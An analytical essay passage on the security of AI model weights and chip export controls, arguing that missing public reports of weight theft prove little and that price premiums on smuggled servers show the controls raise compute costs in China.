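Binance found no evidence that its secret keys had leaked. The thieves took over systems that were allowed to use the keys, and those systems approved the withdrawals. An AI company that encrypts its model weights faces the same danger, because thieves could take over any machine that is allowed to decrypt them.

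### Why public cases mislead

The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights by a state is only weak evidence that the laboratories' defences have held. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the owner may never notice that anyone copied the weights. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that the public knew of none after five thefts.

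Companies also decide what to reveal and when. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Huang did not speak publicly about Nvidia's concerns until almost 18 months later. Binance did not mention the 57 suspected North Korean attacks it had blocked in 2026 until another one succeeded. Without that figure, outsiders would know of only one attack, which succeeded. AI companies rarely publish the number of attacks they stop, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their defences work. They have more reason to publicise distillation by foreign rivals, which supports their case for export controls, than a breach that embarrasses them.

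Prosecutions for chip smuggling are just as ambiguous, because a rise in cases may reflect more smuggling or better detection. Each conviction shows that investigators can catch smugglers, but also that chips had already got past the controls.

The price of smuggled chips is better evidence that the controls have some effect. In one deal listed by Epoch AI, servers with a manufacturer's price of about $180 million sold for about $230 million, or about 28 per cent more. In another, about $50 million of servers sold for $103 million, or about 106 per cent more. Buyers would hardly pay this premium for equipment they could order freely. The controls make computing power more expensive in China, even though large quantities still arrive. Researchers could track the premium over time, but a fall would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that smuggling had become easier or that buyers were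 turning to Chinese chips.
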